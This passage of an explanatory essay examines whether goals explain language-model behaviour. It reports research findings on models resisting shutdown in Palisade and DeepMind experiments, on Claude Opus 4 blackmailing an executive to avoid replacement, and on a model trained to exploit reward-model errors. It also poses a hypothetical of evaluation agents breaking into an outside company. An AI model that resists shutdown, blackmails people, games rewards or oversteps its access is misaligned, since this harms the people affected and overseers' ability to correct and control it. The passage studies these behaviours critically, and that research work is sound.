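These experiments plant a concept and check whether the model reports it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for concepts that are already present in the model and ready to be put into words.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what happens to the model's final layer when an activation at an earlier layer changes slightly. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be its value after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The effects of a small change form a table of numbers called a Jacobian, and the method averages these tables over positions and a thousand texts:

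J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that such an activation makes more likely, now or later, on average over many contexts. The averaging matters because an activation might promote a word in one text without making that word more likely in general.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, and also words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

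Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of these directions the *J-space*. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the model uses the same representations for both reasoning and reporting. If so, those representations could make a later explanation faithful, just as the preeclampsia features may have led Haiku to both its answer and its rationale.

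Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, the J-space in those situations contained concepts such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing them largely undid the improvement. So changing what a model would say about its conduct can change the conduct. However, the training may have created that connection, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model's stated reasons match its real ones.

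Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, including speech. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture or take a position on whether it has experiences. They describe the lens as approximate. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

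Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. If the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" are also outside it, that would help explain why Haiku used them to add but described carrying instead. When a model doesn't mention a hint, the explanation could be different, because a concept can be in the J-space without the model writing it. For example, "halfway" and "done" were in Sonnet 4.5's J-space while it counted, but it never wrote either word.

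## Do goals explain what a model does?

When a model gives no reason for an output, or gives a false one, people often explain the output by a goal. The suspicious observer at the start, for example, claimed that the chatbot answered "Yes" because it aims to please the user. Such a claim can mean different things. Somebody may have written the goal in the prompt, as in "book the cheapest flight". Training may have left the model with a lasting tendency to bring about some result, such as replies that people rate highly. Or the observer may have picked the goal because it fits what the model has done so far, without knowing of anything in the prompt or training that would produce it.

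We can delete a goal from a prompt and run the model again. A tendency learned in training is harder to remove, although the experiments on persona features suggest that researchers can sometimes weaken one. An attributed goal is a hypothesis, and we need to know what it means about the model before we test it.

### Four ways for a goal to explain

Suppose an *agent*, a language model that can act by using tools, books a 6 a.m. flight. An observer says the agent chose this flight because it wanted the cheapest fare.

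The observer might mean that a state inside the agent stood for the cheapest fare and triggered the booking. Jerry Fodor thought of desires roughly this way. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his three conditions for beliefs and desires: they must have content that the world can match or fail to match, they must have causal powers, and the generalizations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of them.

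The goal might instead explain why the agent has the mechanism it has. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. When a room cools, a thermostat's switch closes and the furnace starts. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, and the *structuring cause* is whatever connected the switch to the furnace rather than to the garage door. Training could be a structuring cause of what the agent does. If it rewarded cheap bookings, it may have strengthened the connections by which a low price leads to a purchase. The meaning of the singer's words had no effect on the glass, but what an activation stands for can help explain why training connected it to the output.

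Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a third possibility in 1990, which they called *program explanation*. For example, a sealed flask of water cracks because the water is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass, but the boiling makes it almost certain that some molecules will hit hard enough. Similarly, the agent's goal of getting the cheapest fare might ensure that some chain of activations leads to that fare, whichever website the agent uses and however the site lists the flights.

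Finally, the goal might be a pattern in the agent's behaviour that helps us predict the agent by treating it as rational. Dennett takes this view of beliefs. On its own, the view might imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report the usual answer that treating the system as rational must also explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

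| What the goal is | Evidence it needs | Requires propositional modularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A state that triggers the act | Changing that state changes the act, with any backup held fixed | Yes, at least for the goals we want to tell apart |
| What shaped the mechanism | Training for something else would have produced a different mechanism | No |
| A property that ensures a suitable realizer | The agent reaches the same result by different routes, and stops doing so without the property | No |
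| A pattern that predicts | The goal predicts behaviour in new situations better than its rivals do | No |

The less demanding accounts cannot identify which of Alice's desires sent her to the office today. Her two networks behave identically, so the same patterns fit both. Either desire would have ensured that she went. Her history could explain only why each desire tends to send her there.

The structuring account can also go wrong, because training can produce something other than what it rewards. If the cheapest flight always came first in the training examples, rewarding cheap bookings may have produced an agent that books whichever flight is listed first. We would find out only by giving it a list where the cheapest flight isn't first.

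Some agents have propositional modularity by design. In Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and others built in 2023, each inhabitant has a text file of observations, plans and goals, and a language model reads relevant parts of the file to decide what the inhabitant does next. One inhabitant, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet Fodor's conditions, since their goals are English sentences that directly affect what they do.

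An experimenter could delete the sentence about the party, keep everything else in the file, and see whether the invitations stop. That would be good evidence of the sentence's effect, but it would not tell us much about the language model that reads it. The model may have tendencies from its own training, such as a tendency to write sociable characters in any story about a small town. Unlike the goals in the file, these tendencies may not be separate from one another.

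### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The best-known dispute about a model's goals concerns an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and others at Palisade Research, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

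The models may have resisted because they had been told to finish the problems and nobody had told them to accept the shutdown, although their behavior looks like self-preservation. When the experimenters added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

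Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, so the two sets of figures may come from different setups. According to Live Science, the researchers thought survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions could not fully explain the resistance.

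Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment in 2025, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to ask for the next problem and so accept the shutdown. A model that saved its answers first failed. We therefore can't compare their figures with Palisade's, only with one another. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

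| What Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions said | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and the way to do so is to ask for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also erase the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance, and the request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

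OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The team concluded that it had been unclear to the models which of two instructions took priority. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the team's own when the team tested them in its version of the experiment, so the exact wording evidently matters a lot.

The last row of the table is closest to the test we gave Alice. When a shutdown interrupts the task, we would expect a model to resist if it wants either to survive or to finish the task. Once the task is done, only a wish to survive would give it a reason to resist, and no model resisted then. So in this setting, no model had a wish to survive strong enough to cause resistance on its own. A weaker wish could still have added to the urge to finish when the shutdown interrupted the task.

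The threat of erasure doesn't test for that weaker wish. The team added it only to instructions that already produced perfect compliance, so the result showed that the threat could not override a very clear instruction. Adding the threat to the instructions that produced 84% compliance would have been more informative. A fall to 60%, for example, would have suggested that the threat mattered. The team accepts that a mild preference for survival may exist and thinks this experiment is too noisy to measure it.

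Another difficulty is that behaviour gives evidence about goals only in combination with beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model may disable the shutdown because it takes the warning seriously and wants to survive, or because it thinks the warning is part of the puzzle and wants to solve the puzzle. When the instructions gave no advance notice of a shutdown, Gemini's chain of thought included the question of whether the warning was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply. When the instructions did mention a shutdown, this rose to 89% of the failures, though there were far fewer of them. A chain of thought can omit what influenced the model, but here the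 effects of changing the prompt support the same explanation.

"Unclear instructions" and "self-preservation" are also less opposed than they sound. A model might avoid shutdown only as a means of finishing the task. Many safety researchers worry about this kind of reasoning because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so they expect systems with very different goals to resist being switched off. Thorstad replies that an agent can have several goals, and survival may serve one without serving them all, since the agent may also care about what people want. The results fit his reply, because the models stopped resisting once the prompt ranked the two instructions. They fit equally well with the view that models do reason in this way and that a clear instruction happened to outweigh the reasoning. The two views differ about cases in which nobody thought to give such an instruction,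 and the experiment contains no such case after the clarification.

Thorstad also points out that the study covered one task, that resistance caused no significant harm in that task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models. All thirteen date from 2025, and later models may prioritize the same instructions differently.

A separate experiment by Anthropic comes closer to removing the task. Claude Opus 4 and other models read fictional emails suggesting that an executive planned to shut them down and replace them, and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, the experimenters gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails said the replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed him.

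DeepMind's explanation doesn't cover this case, because there can't be a conflict here between finishing a task and obeying an order. Self-preservation is still only one possible explanation. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers could not say how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests or from suspicion of the scenario, and they suspected a mixture. A version in which the emails proved that the shutdown would benefit the company would at least separate the wish to survive from the bad reasoning.

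### A goal that the investigators had put there

Nobody knew the right answer in these experiments. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden objective and then asking other researchers to find it. The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's replies during training and sometimes reward the wrong things. Marks and his colleagues first trained the language model on texts about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors.

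Training could have given the model a single goal, to do whatever reward models score highly, or a separate habit for each error it had practised exploiting. Either would lead it to put chocolate in recipes. To find out which it had learned, the team tested it on errors that the texts had described but that it had never practised exploiting. It exploited those too, which would be expected if it had the single goal but not if it had only the practised habits.

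One could still object that the texts themselves taught the model the extra habits by associating language models with chocolate. The two explanations make different predictions if the model is convinced that reward models now dislike chocolate. A model with the goal should then leave chocolate out, while a model with the habit should keep including it. The usual advantage of explaining behaviour by goals rather than by a list of habits is that goals predict how behaviour will change when beliefs do.

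Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which failed, could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

These methods support different accounts of how the goal explains the model's behaviour. A search of the training data can reveal what shaped the mechanism, while a sparse autoencoder can identify a candidate for the state that triggers a particular reply. The researchers knew in advance only what they had tried to instil. They inferred from the model's behaviour that they had succeeded, and this inference was fairly strong because they had tested the model on errors outside its training.

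### Inferring a motive after the event

Investigators of a real incident start without a known answer or a controlled comparison. Suppose a large group of agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation break into an outside company's computers. One investigator thinks the agents' goal was to steal the answers, and another thinks it was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Both motives would serve a further goal of scoring well, and both could lead an agent to the same target, so the break-in alone doesn't show which one an agent had. We can distinguish them by what the agents looked for and what they wrote to themselves and one another. For example, if an agent passes over the answers to read about the scoring, it probably didn't break in to steal answers.

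Still, this kind of evidence supports only a cautious conclusion. An agent's account of its purpose is a stated reason and may leave out an influence, as with the unmentioned hints. Agents in contact can also influence one another through their messages. Some may have joined because others were already taking part, in which case a motive that describes the group well could be false of many of its members. A stronger test would run similar agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation and explain the scorer to half of them beforehand. If the second investigator is right, the agents given the explanation should be much less likely to break in.

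### Is it a mistake to speak of goals at all?

Christopher Summerfield and others object to much of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of *scheming*, in which a model is said to pursue its own goals covertly, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields read human traits into their subjects, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what they were testing.

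The criticism is fair when someone offers a single dramatic blackmail transcript as proof that a model wants to live. But it concerns the quality of the evidence, and researchers can answer it with better experiments. DeepMind's team counted actions over thousands of runs and compared conditions designed to separate the rival explanations. They found evidence against self-preservation, though the same design could have produced evidence for it.

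A more sweeping objection is that a language model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next token, so goals add nothing to an explanation of what it does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, answer that one explanation makes another unnecessary only if the two compete and the first is better. They doubt that these two compete, because we accept both neural and psychological explanations of what people do. They also doubt that the mechanical explanation is better. "It multiplied matrices" is true whatever the model outputs, so it doesn't help predict which output the model will produce.

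The claim that a model relies on superficial pattern matching is more useful, since it predicts failure when somebody changes small details of a familiar puzzle. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this prediction doesn't come from the arithmetic, which is equally compatible with pattern matching and with a more general ability. The shutdown dispute supports their point, because the competing explanations, "it wanted to survive" and "it could not tell which instruction came first", are both high-level.

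In a note, they say that anyone who worries about an action having two sufficient causes must either fall back on the neural explanation or accept overdetermination, and that many philosophers would prefer the latter. They concede too much, because Bennett's test rules out overdetermination whenever the activations alone determine which goal the network has. They need to concede this only if having the goal also depends on something outside the network, as representing shapes rather than colours did.

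Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea that chatbots have minds, think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to that idea. An agent with a goal should pursue the same goal by different means, but a model like this seems to adopt a different goal each time.

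They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the goals of the agent that plays chess on Tuesday have nothing to do with the poetry the same model wrote on Monday. This seems right for goals that come from the prompt, but then those goals can explain only a single conversation. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the varied behaviour. That could be true, but almost any polite reply would fit it. To make it an explanation, someone would have to say how pleasing this user would differ from answering correctly or following the prompt, and then check which of these the model does.

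Agents that write software provide better evidence of goals than conversation does. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests, and change their plan when a test fails. A program explanation requires a system to reach one result by whichever route works, as these agents do. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user supplies the goal and that each session starts with no memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than genuine deliberation about norms. They leave open whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

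Patrick Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires, as Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). In Butlin's view, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also have acquired a coherent set of goals through learning and use them in practical reasoning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from designers, so they may lack desires.

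A goal in a prompt can explain a model's behaviour, whoever chose the goal. Similarly, a soldier's orders explain why he digs a trench even if he has no personal desire for one, because with different orders he would have dug elsewhere. Who chose the goal matters more if we want to know whether the model has values of its own than if we want to know why it did something.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend *modest inflationism*, the view that we can attribute beliefs and desires to language models if we understand these in an undemanding way, as Fodor did, for example, while remaining much more cautious about consciousness. They consider the objection that Fodor's account may be false of human belief, so that a model could meet its conditions without believing anything. If "belief" just means "whatever meets these conditions", the claim that models have beliefs becomes trivial. They answer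 that the conditions pick out a real and simpler kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. An experimenter can test how such a state affects an output without deciding whether it deserves to be called mental.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that people reliably recognize when a chatbot has answered a question, and that answering makes sense only together with a whole network of beliefs and intentions. But recognizing an answer probably can't establish that the chatbot has these beliefs and intentions. The machine that prints random syllogisms could happen to print the right reply to a question, and a reader would take it as an answer until they learned how the machine worked.

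To look for a belief or a goal inside the model instead, researchers need a way to recognize one. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose for beliefs. A belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other belief-like states, be readable by the same method across different topics, and affect what the model does. Existing methods fall short of this standard. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they had apparently learned something that merely accompanied truth in the original examples. A probe for a wish to survive could fail in the same way, by responding to any text about machines being switched off.
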